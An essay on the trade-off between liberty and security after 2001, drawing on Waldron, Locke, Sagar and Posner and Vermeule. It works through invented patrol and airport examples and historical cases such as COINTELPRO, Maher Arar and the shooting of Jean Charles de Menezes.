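If people are not equally safe, officials need a way to decide which distribution of safety is best. Waldron mentions several, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose 900,000 of the country's residents live in suburbs and 100,000 in a city centre where violence is more common. The government has 100 police patrols and must decide how many to send to the centre. The table gives each resident's annual risk of dying by violence.

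| Patrols in the centre | Risk in the suburbs (per 100,000) | Risk in the centre (per 100,000) | Total deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 105 |
| 20 | 6 | 30 | 84 |
| 30 | 8 | 20 | 92 |
| 50 | 11 | 11 | 110 |

Officials who want to maximize total security will send 20 patrols, because that leads to the fewest deaths. They accept that people in the centre will face five times as much risk as people in the suburbs.

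Officials might instead try to make the greatest number of people safe. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes came close to this when he wrote that a ruler has done his duty if he has tried to provide for the welfare of "as many of them as possible". Waldron, in his longer article on security, calls the idea "the greatest security of the greatest number". Suppose a person counts as safe if her risk is no more than 5 in 100,000. Sending 10 patrols makes 900,000 people safe, while the other plans make nobody safe. Officials would therefore send 10, even though 21 more people would die than with 20 patrols. The result also depends heavily on the definition of "safe". If a risk of 11 in 100,000 counted as safe, 50 patrols would make all one million people safe and would be the best plan.

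Hobbes settled for keeping as many people as possible safe because he thought a ruler can act only through general laws. Waldron objects that Hobbes never shows why a ruler may not also intervene in particular cases. In the example, the government can move a patrol to a street that needs one.

A third approach is to guarantee each person a minimum level of safety. The best-known argument for it is by the philosopher Henry Shue, who defends a basic right to physical security in *Security and Subsistence*, a chapter of his book *Basic Rights*. This is a right not to be subjected to murder, torture, mayhem, rape or assault, and he calls it basic because people who lack it cannot enjoy any other right. No government can reduce the risk of murder to zero, so in practice a guarantee must mean protection up to some level. If nobody may face a risk above 20 in 100,000, the government must send either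 30 patrols or 50. Officials who meet this minimum and then save as many lives as they can will send 30. Compared with sending 20, this prevents ten deaths in the centre and allows eighteen more in the suburbs.

Waldron also asks whether security should be subject to principles of distributive justice, as income and wealth are in Rawls's theory. Rawls held that shares of these goods should be equal unless an inequality makes the worst-off people better off than they would be under equality. By that standard, the government should send 50 patrols. Everyone then faces a risk of 11 in 100,000, and the worst-off people face a higher risk under every other plan. But 110 people die, 26 more than with 20 patrols.

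The greatest-number approach is the hardest to defend. Once officials have made the suburbs safe, they have no reason to care whether people in the centre face a risk of 60 in 100,000 or 600. Strict equality is also hard to accept when it leads to 26 more deaths a year. A guaranteed minimum avoids both extremes, but somebody has to decide how high to set it, and a higher minimum will mean more deaths in the suburbs. The public-good argument doesn't help in choosing among the four plans, since the police protect everybody, in Olson's sense, under all of them.

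### People who became less safe

In the patrol example, people in the centre die because the police fail to protect them from murderers, but sometimes the police themselves are the danger. On 22 July 2005, fifteen days after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, a plain-clothes officer at Stockwell Underground station shot Jean Charles de Menezes seven times. He was a 27-year-old Brazilian electrician on his way to work. The officers involved said he had looked and acted like one of the suspects they were watching. Waldron writes in The New York Review of Books that Britain's anti-terrorist measures, which included instructions to use deadly force, made de Menezes "radically less safe".

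The shooting was connected to the policy, because officers who may shoot on suspicion will sometimes shoot the wrong person. The police kept the policy afterwards. According to DomPrep's *License to Kill*, the commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, Ian Blair, apologised for the death but told a parliamentary hearing that "the essential thrust of the tactics remains the same". He argued that the police must have some way to stop a suicide bomber who is determined to kill.

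Blair may have been right that the policy would save more lives than it took. Suppose that it prevents ten deaths a year among a million passengers, and that the police kill one innocent man a year, always from among 10,000 men who resemble the suspects. The policy saves nine lives on balance. Each passenger's risk falls by 1 in 100,000, including that of the 10,000 men. But these men also face a new risk of 1 in 10,000 from the police, ten times as large as the risk they have escaped, so they would be safer without the policy.

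O'Neill (2007), in *Policing and its consequences*, adds that it matters who does the killing. He stresses that the people who shot de Menezes were "the representatives of a democratic state", and complains that advocates of hard-headed policing overlook the moral difference between harm done by others and harm done by the state. Someone who accepts this can still think the policy justified, but she will want stronger evidence that it saves lives than she would if she simply subtracted the one death from the ten.

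American officials deliberately made Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, less safe. Bellamy's *No pain, no gain?* describes how they detained him on 26 September 2002 while he was changing planes in New York on his way home from a holiday in Tunisia. Someone had photographed him drinking coffee with a suspected terrorist. The officials held him for 13 days without charge, then put him in leg-irons and flew him out of the country. He spent about a year in a dark, damp cell in Syria, where his jailers tortured him, at one point beating him for hours with a frayed electrical cable. Syria released Arar, who had no connection with terrorism, in October 2003 after Canada intervened.

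Alberto Gonzales, who was attorney general from 2005 to 2007, said that Syria had promised not to torture Arar. Waldron finds this very odd, because the U.S. government did not trust Syria's word on anything else and could have sent Arar to Canada, where he lived. Cole and his co-author Jules Lobel conclude that the only conceivable reason for choosing Syria was to have him tortured. Canadian Lawyer's *Wall of secrecy* names three other foreign-born men who lived in Canada and were allegedly tortured in Syria or Egypt, arguably with the knowledge or complicity of Canadian agencies.

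Arar lost his liberty, but he also lost security in the most ordinary sense, which is protection from violent attack. It would therefore be misleading to say that he gave up liberty for other people's security, and even someone who puts security before liberty has a reason to object to what happened to him. The objection is especially strong on Shue's account, since freedom from torture is part of the minimum everyone is owed, however much safer other people become.

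Arar's treatment may not have made other people safer either. Cole and Lobel argue that abusive detention and interrogation discourage Muslim communities and foreign governments from cooperating, and help terrorists find recruits. Waldron cites the Arar case as an example of the likely damage to cooperation with Canada. *Uneasy Neighbors* (2012) counts it among the "major irritants" between the two countries, but also says that their cooperation was close and intensified over the following decade. Cole and Lobel's broader claim was that the government's strategy was making an attack more likely, but Waldron points out that years had passed without one. If they are nevertheless right, the harm was public, and even the strategy's supporters could not escape it.

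### Safety that depends on ethnicity

People think of their security as lasting into the future, so what officials do to one person can worry others. If officials make a man less safe today to protect my neighbour, she may wonder whether they will one day make her less safe to protect somebody else. Waldron anticipates the obvious reply that a white American who does not look Arab or dress like a Muslim has little reason to fear that officials will detain or torture people like him.

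Waldron argues that such a person, though still physically safe, may have lost his security as an equal citizen. He used to feel secure because he was an American, and other Americans could feel secure for the same reason. Now he feels secure because he is a white American, or an American who does not look Arab. He is relying on membership of a narrower group, which he might find shameful in other contexts, instead of on the standing he shares with his fellow citizens.

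Waldron says only that the loss of equal citizenship *may* matter to those who are made safer, and someone who never cared about equal citizenship will not feel it. The loss is also trivial compared with a year in a Syrian cell. It is important because it falls on the majority. A person who values living among equals gives up something for his safety even when somebody else is the one who goes to jail.

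The minority loses much more. In *Security and democratic equality*, Milstein (2020) observes that when politicians say "we" must choose a balance between liberty and security, they assume that the people choosing are equals and will remain so. Members of a minority who know the police will use emergency powers mainly against them would have to agree to be equal citizens only in quiet times, and "a part-time equal is not an equal". They would also have less standing in any later debate about whether to end the powers. Milstein allows that free and equal citizens might accept such an arrangement if none of them knew in advance who would lose, as in the imaginary lottery for places in jail, but in reality they can usually predict who will.

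A law written in neutral terms can still burden some people more than others, because some people depend more on legal protections. Milstein gives the example of the American Supreme Court decisions in the 1960s that strengthened rights during police searches and questioning. The rights belong to everyone, but the judges acted because the older rules had left poor and minority suspects exposed to abuse. If a government suspended these protections for everyone, people whom the police never suspect would hardly notice.

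Waldron thinks security is partly a shared good, though not in the way economists usually mean. He was among the 99.999 per cent of Americans who survived 11 September 2001. Had there been three such attacks, he would almost certainly have been among the 99.997 per cent who survived. Based on his own odds alone, he had little reason to care whether there was one attack or three, yet no country would treat two more as unimportant. He concludes that people also want security for the way of life they share.

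Ian Loader and Neil Walker, who write about policing, suggest that very aggressive policing might make some people safer while degrading security as a public good, because it would distribute civil liberties unequally. Waldron finds this plausible up to a point, but insists that security must still be based on the physical safety of individuals. He seems right, because if security meant mainly good relations among citizens, a government could claim to have improved it while more people were being killed.

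### When people in danger want more protection

Considering who is safe can also favour stronger security measures. Suppose that guards in a country where terrorists attack buses propose to search every bag at the bus station. Passengers would lose a few minutes each day, but they would also be less likely to die. A car owner who opposes the searches in the name of liberty has nothing at stake, because he neither queues at the station nor rides the bus. Other people would bear the consequences of his preference, as they would for the voter who supports detaining foreigners.

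Milstein uses "privileged indifference" for the idea that people accept harsh measures because they expect the burden to fall on others. People can be just as indifferent to a danger they do not share. In the patrol example, a government that sends only 10 patrols to the centre leaves residents there with twelve times the suburban risk. Sending ten more would save thirty lives a year in the centre but lead to nine more deaths in the suburbs. Suppose the extra patrols work only if officers have wider powers to stop and search people in the centre. A suburban resident may sincerely oppose those powers on principle, but if he succeeds, his own risk stays at 5 in 100,000 instead of rising to 6, while the risk in the centre stays at 60 instead of falling to 30.

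Even if stop-and-search powers make everyone in a neighbourhood safer, that does not settle whether officers should have them, because residents will not all bear the same burden. Officers may stop young men constantly and older women hardly ever. Young men would then be giving up liberty for safety that older women also enjoy. The trade-off would be less one-sided if young men were also the most likely murder victims, since they would gain the most from the patrols. An average for the whole neighbourhood would not show officials how these burdens and benefits are distributed. Nor can a resident who welcomes the searches accept them on behalf of one who does not.

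More police power may also fail to provide the protection that people in dangerous places want. After September 2001 the Department of Homeland Security gave local police large grants to fight terrorism, and many surplus weapons and armoured vehicles from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq went to the same forces. Milstein reports that the police used very little of this money and equipment for counter-terrorism, but paramilitary tactics became more common in everyday policing. He cites an ACLU finding that 42 per cent of the people affected when SWAT teams carried out search warrants were Black, and 12 per cent were Latino. The figures do not show how much of this was due to counter-terrorism, since the trend had begun with the war on drugs in the 1980s. But the public had not blamed Black Americans for the attacks, so Milstein's example suggests that new police powers can fall on a minority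 even when it is not a scapegoat.

Black Americans also missed out on a protection they had been close to winning. In the summer of 2001, a bill against racial profiling had wide bipartisan support in Congress. It stalled after the September 11 attacks, when officials said that limits on profiling would hamper the fight against terrorism. A resident of a violent neighbourhood could reasonably have wanted both the bill and more police patrols, because she needed protection from crime and from officers who might mistake her son for a criminal.

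## How giving up liberty enlarges power that can be abused

According to the power critique, a measure that reduces liberty also enlarges the power of whoever applies it, and that power is itself a danger. Officials could misuse it even if everybody gave up the same liberty and gained the same safety.

The rule on search warrants requires a police officer who wants to search a house to first persuade a judge that there is a good reason. The rule sometimes prevents a search that would have found a bomb, but it also prevents officers from searching the home of a journalist who has embarrassed the government, or of a neighbour they dislike. A legislature cannot lift the rule for bombers and keep it for journalists, because telling them apart was the judge's job. Repealing the rule puts residents in less danger from bombers but more danger from the police.

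Waldron observes that a demand for civil liberties is often a demand for security, for instance against arbitrary imprisonment. Macdonald mentions critics who fear that weaker safeguards will endanger people's "security against the state". If these critics are right, a government that repeals the warrant rule and reports only the lower risk from bombers leaves out a loss of security as well as a loss of liberty.

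Even a seat belt law, which takes away only a trivial freedom, can give police a reason to arrest people. In 1997 a police officer in Lago Vista, Texas, handcuffed Gail Atwater and took her to jail because she and her children were not wearing seat belts. The maximum penalty was a $50 fine, but the Supreme Court upheld the arrest in 2001.

The critique is strongest when a measure removes a limit on what officials may do. A stronger cockpit door makes passengers safer without giving anyone power over them, and a detective who still needs a warrant adds little danger of abuse. In a passage published by the Hoover Institution, Philip Bobbitt links the common fear of police and intelligence agencies to the picture of a needle that moves between the state's power and the people's rights. But someone can reject that picture, and agree that some increases in state power protect liberty, while still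 fearing an agency that no longer answers to a judge.

### Locke's polecats and lions

The philosophical argument behind the power critique is more than three hundred years old. Thomas Hobbes held that people should give up their natural liberty to a sovereign, who would protect them from one another and from foreigners. As Waldron notes, Hobbes said little about what security is. He came closest to a definition when he wrote that a man is secure if the sovereign's power could deter the doer of any violence he can foresee. Hobbes was thinking of robbers and hostile neighbours, but read strictly, the definition also covers violence by the sovereign, whose own power does not deter him. A subject who has reason to expect such violence is therefore not secure by Hobbes's own standard.

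In *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), Locke argued against absolute rule. He held that people leave the state of nature because everyone there judges his own case, and that political society gives them a common judge. But an absolute monarch both makes the laws and carries them out, so a subject he wrongs has nobody to appeal to. Locke concluded that this subject is worse off than in the state of nature, where he could at least defend himself, and that he faces a man "corrupted with flattery, and armed with power".

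Locke granted that an absolute monarch may provide laws and courts to settle quarrels among his subjects. He saw this as no sign of goodwill, since anyone who profits from working animals will stop them from hurting each other. Anyone who asks what protects the subjects from the monarch is told that the question is seditious. Locke wrote that people who accept this arrangement take care to avoid the harm that polecats and foxes may do them, but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

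Hobbes argued that a ruler's strength depends on the strength of his subjects, so he gains nothing by harming them. Locke's comparison of subjects to animals answers this argument fairly well. A farmer wants to keep his herd alive, but this does not protect any particular cow. Similarly, a government that depends on its people's prosperity may still find it useful to imprison a few of them.

*Terrorizing Criminal Law* notes that Waldron cites Locke's passage in his chapter on the image of balance. One objection is that Locke was writing about absolute monarchs, while the governments that took new powers after 2001 had courts and elections. The legal scholar Ian Turner asks whether the state is still a significant threat to individual freedom in Locke's sense. But in his doctoral thesis, he criticises theories like Hobbes's for paying too little attention to genuine fears that the state can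 threaten security.

Locke objected that the subjects of an absolute monarch had nobody to appeal to. Giving up one civil liberty does not create an absolute monarchy, but a government can put some people in the same position while everybody else keeps their rights. The immigration detainees of 2001 came close to this, because a government lawyer could block a judge's release order simply by filing an appeal. Detention without a hearing and surveillance that its targets never discover are much closer to Locke's case than measures people can challenge before a judge, such as bag searches at a station.

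### Danger averted and danger created

Careful balancing requires comparing the danger a measure averts with the danger it creates. Suppose a new power cuts the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. This averts an average of ten deaths a year (1 per cent of 1,000). Suppose the power also adds a 0.1 per cent chance each year that officials will abuse it on a large scale and ruin 20,000 lives, for example through false imprisonment or the loss of a career. This creates an average of 20 victims a year (0.1 per cent of 20,000).

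The measure does more harm than good if a ruined life is more than half as bad as a death, and the harm and benefit are equal if it is exactly half as bad. The result also depends on the 0.1 per cent figure, as the table shows.

| Yearly chance of large-scale abuse | Expected victims a year | Deaths averted a year | How bad a ruined life must be for the two to be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 10 | Five times as bad as a death |
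| 0.05% | 10 | 10 | As bad as a death |
| 0.1% | 20 | 10 | Half as bad as a death |
| 0.5% | 100 | 10 | A tenth as bad as a death |

Almost everyone would accept the measure in the top row and reject it in the bottom row. But it would be very hard to find out which row is correct, because even a century without abuse would be weak evidence of how large the risk was. If the chance of abuse is 0.01 per cent a year, a country has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a century without any. At 0.1 per cent a year, that chance is 90 per cent, and at 0.5 per cent it is still 61 per cent.

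The chance that officials will abuse a power is harder to estimate than the chance of a major attack. Nobody knows the chance of an attack to within a percentage point, let alone whether a measure has halved it. But investigators can at least study present plots, the people behind them and the weapons they could get. The chance of abuse depends on who will hold office in ten or thirty years, because a legislature that gives a power to ministers it trusts also gives it to their successors. Abuse is also most likely in the conditions that lead officials to ask for a power. *Civil Liberties in an Era of Mass Terrorism* finds that the worst infringements of civil liberties have come in wartime, when the courts usually go along with the government.

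This argument, unlike Nozick's objection to sacrificing some people for others, should trouble people who judge policies by total welfare. They have no reason to count deaths that terrorists cause and leave out harm that officials cause. If they reply that the chance of abuse is small, they need an argument for that, since the table shows that even a small chance may change the result.

### Two powers that officials abused

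The history of American wiretapping shows how far the use of a power can depart from its original purpose. In May 1940, while Germany was overrunning western Europe, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised wiretaps on people suspected of subversive activities, including spies. He asked his attorney general to keep them to a minimum and, so far as possible, to limit them to aliens. In 1946 Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew the authority, quoting Roosevelt's memorandum but leaving out the sentence with these limits. In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved an FBI wiretap on the civil rights leader Martin Luther King, an American citizen, because one of King's advisers allegedly had ties to the Communist Party.

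By then the FBI had been running a secret programme called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", for seven years. It started the programme in 1956 to disrupt the Communist Party, and later extended it to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black organisations and the student left. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate, reported in 1976 that the FBI had approved 2,370 separate actions over fifteen years. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired, and one letter told a Chicago gang leader that the Black Panthers planned to have him killed. In 1964 the FBI posted King a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with an anonymous note that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

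The committee concluded that many of these methods would have been "intolerable in a democratic society" even if every target had been violent, and many were not. It also questioned how much the FBI's broader domestic intelligence work had improved safety. It cited an official estimate that only 1.3 per cent of the 17,528 investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a prosecution and conviction. That figure understates the benefit if the FBI also prevented violence without going to court, as its defenders say it did against the Klan, but it is hard to see how harassing King prevented any violence.

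COINTELPRO gives a rough idea of which numbers belong in the table. If each of its 2,370 actions had ruined one life, the average over the 86 years since Roosevelt's memorandum would be about 28 victims a year, close to the 20 in the example. The true figure could be much lower or higher, because many of the actions were petty and others harmed several people at once. Still, the comparison suggests that the risk in the example is plausible. It also shows that abuse can happen steadily rather than in a single catastrophe, since the FBI approved about three of these actions a week.

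In 1972, a year after the programme ended, the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a judge's warrant to wiretap domestic groups for national security. In a passage that Waldron quotes, the Court called the idea of domestic security inherently vague and warned of the "temptation to utilize such surveillance to oversee political dissent". Because the idea is vague, officials deciding whether a protest movement threatens security may honestly confuse a threat to the country with a threat to the government.

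The treatment of prisoners after September 2001 is a more recent example. Most people agreed that the United States had to capture and question suspected terrorists. Congress had made torture a crime in 1994, and Waldron stresses that neither this law nor the treaties against torture changed after the attacks. Interrogators nevertheless beat prisoners, some of them to death, and repeatedly nearly drowned others. Waldron quotes an FBI agent who more than once found a prisoner chained hand and foot on the floor of an interview room without food or water, in most cases after 18 to 24 hours or longer. The Bush administration always denied that it had ordered or tolerated torture, but Waldron thinks it was probably being disingenuous.

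The law on torture was as strict as a law can be, but it did little for prisoners who could not reach a lawyer or a court. Waldron argues that torture spreads once officials have permitted it, and affects how a state carries out its other functions. His evidence doesn't establish so broad a claim, and he also reports resistance inside the government. Military lawyers protested against the brutal methods more consistently than clergymen or moral philosophers did, though their protests did not save the prisoners who died.

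### Whether emergency powers outlast the emergency

Critics often compare emergency powers to a ratchet, arguing that governments take new powers in a crisis and keep them afterwards, so that each crisis begins with less liberty than the one before. Waldron's essay on balance, reprinted in *Civil Rights and Security* (2017), similarly opens with the remark that "the state is always looking to limit liberty". The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman worries that the public's demand for reassurance after each attack lets politicians pass more and more repressive laws. But *Who Holds the Balance?* (Sagar 2009) reports that Ackerman also describes a "common law cycle" of crisis, violation and repentance, which implies that liberty comes back.

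The comparison of dangers depends heavily on how long the threat and the power each last. In the second row of the table, the measure averts ten deaths and creates ten expected victims each year. If a ruined life is as bad as a death, the measure breaks even while the threat lasts. But if the threat disappears after ten years and the power stays in force for fifty, the measure averts 100 deaths and creates 500 expected victims.

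Britain has replaced temporary emergency powers with permanent ones and extended some emergency rules to ordinary crimes. In November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Governments kept renewing and re-enacting it until 2000, when Parliament replaced it with a permanent law. In 1988 the government let courts in Northern Ireland, where it was fighting the Irish Republican Army, draw unfavourable conclusions from a suspect's silence. Six years later Parliament adopted a similar rule for England and Wales, where it applied to ordinary crimes such as burglary.

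The notes to *Terrorizing Criminal Law* also describe powers that shrank. In 2006 Parliament extended the time police could hold terrorism suspects without charge from 14 days to 28, but the extension lapsed, and by early 2012 the limit was 14 days again. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a power that let the police stop and search people without suspecting them of anything, and police use of terrorism stop-and-search powers then fell by 90 per cent. Neither change fully restored the earlier position. The limit on detention without charge, for example, had been seven days until 2003.

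In December 2004, Britain's highest court ruled against the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Macdonald reports that eight of the nine judges found against the government. British suspects remained free, and Baroness Hale, one of the judges, reasoned that if it was not necessary to lock them up, it could not be necessary to lock up the foreigners. The prime minister and the home secretary responded that their main responsibility was the nation's security. In 2005, Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects in their own homes. These were milder than prison, but ministers could also use them against citizens. A weaker form replaced them in 2011.

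Abuse of a power can become a reason for keeping it. When he took office in January 2009, President Obama promised to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay. That November, Waldron explained that some prisoners could not go home because their own governments might torture them, and that officials were afraid to free others because American abuse might have made them more dangerous. The prison still held fifteen men in January 2025.

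The British cases suggest that powers seldom end by themselves. A court intervened in two of them, and in a third the law had a time limit. Anyone estimating the danger from a new power should therefore expect it to last well beyond the emergency unless something in the law makes it end. But the examples here don't support the claim that liberty never returns, and a list of examples can't show how often it does. People remember powers that lasted for decades and forget ones that lapsed quietly, so any list will probably make persistence look more common than it is.

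### Who controls the evidence

Comparing the danger averted with the danger created requires facts, many of which are secret. Sagar, a political theorist, argues that writers on the balance between liberty and security have largely overlooked this. He illustrates the problem with an invented country, Peacestan, whose government announces that a neighbour, Warstan, probably intends to invade and that only curfews can meet the threat. The citizens ask how likely an invasion is and why a curfew would help prevent one. The government replies that it can't answer without exposing its sources and plans. Then newspapers report, from intelligence documents, that Warstan's army is buying industrial chemicals and gas masks. The public panics, and the doubters decide that it is better to be safe than sorry. Sagar remarks that they would have reacted differently if they had known that Warstan was collecting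 party masks.

Sagar separates two government decisions. The first is how serious the threat is and what people should give up to meet it, and any citizen can have an opinion on this. The second is how much harm publishing the evidence would do, and democracies usually leave this to the executive. Sagar calls whoever makes the second decision the gatekeeper. Others are formally free to judge the threat, but only the gatekeeper can judge it with full information, and it can choose to release evidence that favours its own policy.

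The citizens might demand to see the files to check whether the government exaggerated. But the government must first decide whether publishing them would be safe, and people are asking for the files because they don't trust its decisions. It may withhold them to protect its chances at the next election rather than the country.

In the earlier example, suppose officials announce that a new power will cut the yearly chance of an attack from 2 per cent to 1, while the estimate in secret reports is a cut from 0.2 per cent to 0.1. The power would then avert one death a year instead of ten, and even conscientious citizens would overestimate its benefit tenfold. The risk of abuse is even harder for them to estimate, because the best guide to it is past abuse, which officials can also keep secret. The FBI hid COINTELPRO from the public for nearly fifteen years, and outsiders would have underestimated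 the danger during that time.

Sagar uses this argument against several proposals for better balancing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends cost-benefit analysis as a cure for excessive fear. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, such an analysis would have required estimates of how likely it was that Saddam Hussein was obtaining nuclear materials, that he wanted them for weapons, and that he would use those weapons. The governments that favoured war controlled the evidence on all three points. Judges also depend on officials for information. According to press reports in 2002, the secret court that has authorised domestic intelligence surveillance since 1978 had refused only one of more than 10,000 applications. The applications may have been sound, but the court heard only the government's side, and the public had no way to check.

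Ackerman suggests giving opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the intelligence services, with immediate access to all documents. Sagar doubts this would work, because legislators tend to defer to the executive in a crisis, and the heads of the services, who owe their jobs to the executive, may mislead the committees. An independent regulator would be another gatekeeper. Somebody always has to decide what the public may see, and the public cannot check those decisions without seeing the secrets.

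Sagar also doesn't think citizens should respond by disbelieving everything. If they ignore official estimates and have no reliable ones of their own, they have no sound basis for judgment. Other critics object that democracies instead protect civil liberties too zealously. Sagar replies that he cannot settle this empirical question, and that even if the critics are right, officials could still unfairly win support for harmful measures.

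Sagar thinks no institution can reliably prevent such manipulation, so he looks for ways to expose it afterwards. One is regular changes of government, since new officials may publish what their predecessors concealed, though they may also keep quiet to protect the state's reputation or to avoid a precedent that could be used against them. Another is whistleblowing by officials, which can work much faster but is illegal. Sagar wants whistleblowers to act openly, so that the public can judge their motives and pardon them if they were right. He distrusts anonymous leaks because leakers can choose documents that help their own side.

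The way COINTELPRO was exposed would not meet his standard. On 8 March 1971, activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole its files and sent copies to newspapers. The FBI ended the programme the following month. The burglars were not officials, and most of them kept their identities secret until 2014, but the public learned about the programme because these burglars broke the law anonymously.

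Sagar's last remedy is a permanent body to judge past decisions. Its members would be chosen at random from a pool of qualified people and could only praise or blame. He argues that they would have less reason to favour their own party if they had no power to punish. The body would acknowledge the wrong done to victims and might make compensation possible later. But it would still need the documents, which the government could keep withholding.

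Sagar may be too pessimistic about what outsiders can learn, because events sometimes show whether official claims were true. American forces occupied Iraq and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and in 2004 a Senate committee published a long report on the faulty intelligence. The truth came out within about a year, but the war had already begun. Some claims are never tested. If Warstan does not invade, for example, the government of Peacestan can say that the curfew worked.

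## The case for accepting trade-offs

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who teach law at Chicago and Harvard, grant in *Online Symposium* (2007) that a powerful executive is dangerous and that the costs are real, but add that nobody has proposed a serious alternative to a government dominated by the executive. They think the only remaining question is whether officials should have a little more power or a little less when a new threat appears. After September 2001, they thought officials clearly should have more, because terrorists could reach the United States more easily than before and kill more people. Their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the best-known defence of trade-offs from that period, argues that a government in an emergency should be free to use any legal instrument that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

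### The security-liberty frontier

The argument starts with a diagram borrowed from economics, in which Posner and Vermeule put liberty on one axis and security on the other. Blackman (2011), in *The Social Cost Frontier*, compares it to the textbook curve that shows how much butter a country can produce for each quantity of guns. The security-liberty frontier is the set of policies at which a government cannot get more of either without giving up some of the other. A government whose policy is below the frontier can have more of both.

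Suppose an airport authority can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Hours passengers lose each year | Deaths prevented each year |
|---|---|---|
| No searches | 0 | 0 |
| Old scanners | 3 million | 20 |
| New scanners | 1 million | 25 |
| New scanners and a hand search of every bag | 4 million | 30 |

An authority that uses the old scanners is below the frontier, because buying new ones would save passengers two million hours and prevent five more deaths. It would therefore be wrong to tell passengers that they must choose between liberty and safety. Once the new scanners are in place, the authority can no longer increase either liberty or safety without reducing the other. Preventing another five deaths will take three million hours of passengers' time, and somebody has to decide whether that is worth it.

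Many critics have objected that liberty is part of security, or that governments often restrict liberty for no benefit. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replies that both points are consistent with the thesis, which concerns only governments that have reached the frontier, and that everyone should accept it. The thesis is hard to deny on this reading, and Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) calls the frontier's existence "unassailable". But it does not show that any actual measure gained safety by giving up liberty, because that requires knowing that the government was on the frontier when it acted.

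Posner and Vermeule think that governments are usually on or near the frontier between liberty and security. In a passage that Opinio Juris reprints, they write that a rational and well-functioning government will already be on the frontier when an emergency begins. By this they mean a government that makes no systematic errors of judgment, tries to maximize the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty afterwards as it was to restrict it. The claim is somewhat plausible because voters want to be both safe and free, so officials have little to gain by neglecting a change that would provide more of both. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, a critical review, reports that Posner and Vermeule doubt whether American government has any "slack" left.

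Opinio Juris' *Is the Empirical Irrelevant?* (2007) objects that one cannot simply assume these conditions. Whether an administration cares about everyone's welfare and whether it will give liberty back are questions of fact, and the post suggests that the Bush administration would probably have failed to meet either condition. This is a fair objection to the claim about the frontier, but Posner and Vermeule have another argument that does not require a government to meet these conditions.

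### Why judges might do harm

Their second argument compares governments with courts. They concede that governments make mistakes in emergencies, but argue that this happens no more than at other times and that judges cannot be relied on to correct the mistakes. They therefore want judges to uphold an emergency measure whenever it has any rational basis, which they admit means "almost always".

An invented example shows why this could be right even if the government is often wrong. Suppose it adopts 100 emergency measures, of which 70 do more good than harm and 30 do more harm than good. Judges who strike down 60 per cent of the bad measures and 30 per cent of the good ones will stop 18 bad measures and 21 good ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the country would have been better off if they had not intervened. Judges who strike down 80 per cent of the bad measures and only 10 per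 cent of the good ones will stop 24 bad measures and 7 good ones, which is a clear improvement. Posner and Vermeule think that in emergencies courts tend towards the first result, because judges have limited information and little expertise in security. Critics therefore have to show that judges can recognise the government's mistakes, not only that the government makes them.

The argument is strongest where a court would have to choose a security policy, such as how many soldiers to station at airports, and weaker where a judge has to decide whether there is any evidence against a particular prisoner. The immigration judges who ordered releases after September 2001 could see that the government had produced no evidence without needing a theory of counter-terrorism.

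Posner and Vermeule also answer the main arguments that governments do worse in emergencies. One is that officials may panic, and so overestimate the benefits of security measures and underestimate the loss of liberty. They reply that fear can improve decisions by overcoming inertia, and that judges can panic too. Vermeule adds that people may also panic about their own government. History News Network's *Libertarian Panics* quotes him as writing that "panicked crowds may run in any direction". Someone who has read about a secret police force may greatly exaggerate the chance that a modest new power will lead to one.

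Another reason is majority bias, the tendency of voters to support measures that protect them at the expense of a minority. The authors reply that a self-interested majority might just as easily demand too much liberty. In the earlier example of police patrols, suburban voters might reject searches that would protect people in a dangerous city centre. But a bias that could run either way does not necessarily do so equally often. The contrast between the rejected identity card and the detention of thousands of foreign nationals suggests that after September 2001 the majority protected its own liberty more carefully than other people's.

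They are equally unpersuaded by the ratchet claim, saying nobody has identified a mechanism that would make emergency powers persist. Yet in 2007 they wrote that the emergency, in a broad sense, never ends. They predicted that a Democratic president would keep the whole range of Bush's methods, including detention and coercive interrogation. They were partly right. President Obama kept the prison at Guantánamo Bay and most of the surveillance powers, but he banned coercive interrogation two days after taking office.

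If greater power is permanent, it matters more what will prevent its misuse. Posner and Vermeule rely on elections, political competition and limited public scrutiny. These may protect most citizens fairly well, but foreign detainees cannot vote, and voters cannot punish abuses that officials keep secret.

### Richard Posner and Cole's reply

Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father and a federal appeals judge until 2017, preferred to weigh liberty against security case by case. In *Security Versus Civil Liberties* (2001), he argued that constitutional law is flexible and meant to adapt to circumstances. CounterPunch's *Do We Fear Freedom?* (2002) quotes his view that governments should curtail civil liberties "to the extent that the benefits in greater security outweigh the costs".

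This method does not always favour the government. In 1999 Posner ruled against police roadblocks in Indiana, where officers were stopping drivers at random to look for evidence of crime (Fletcher, 2003, *The Cliché That "The Constitution Is Not a Suicide Pact"*). He accepted that a real emergency might justify such searches, but found that "no such urgency has been shown here".

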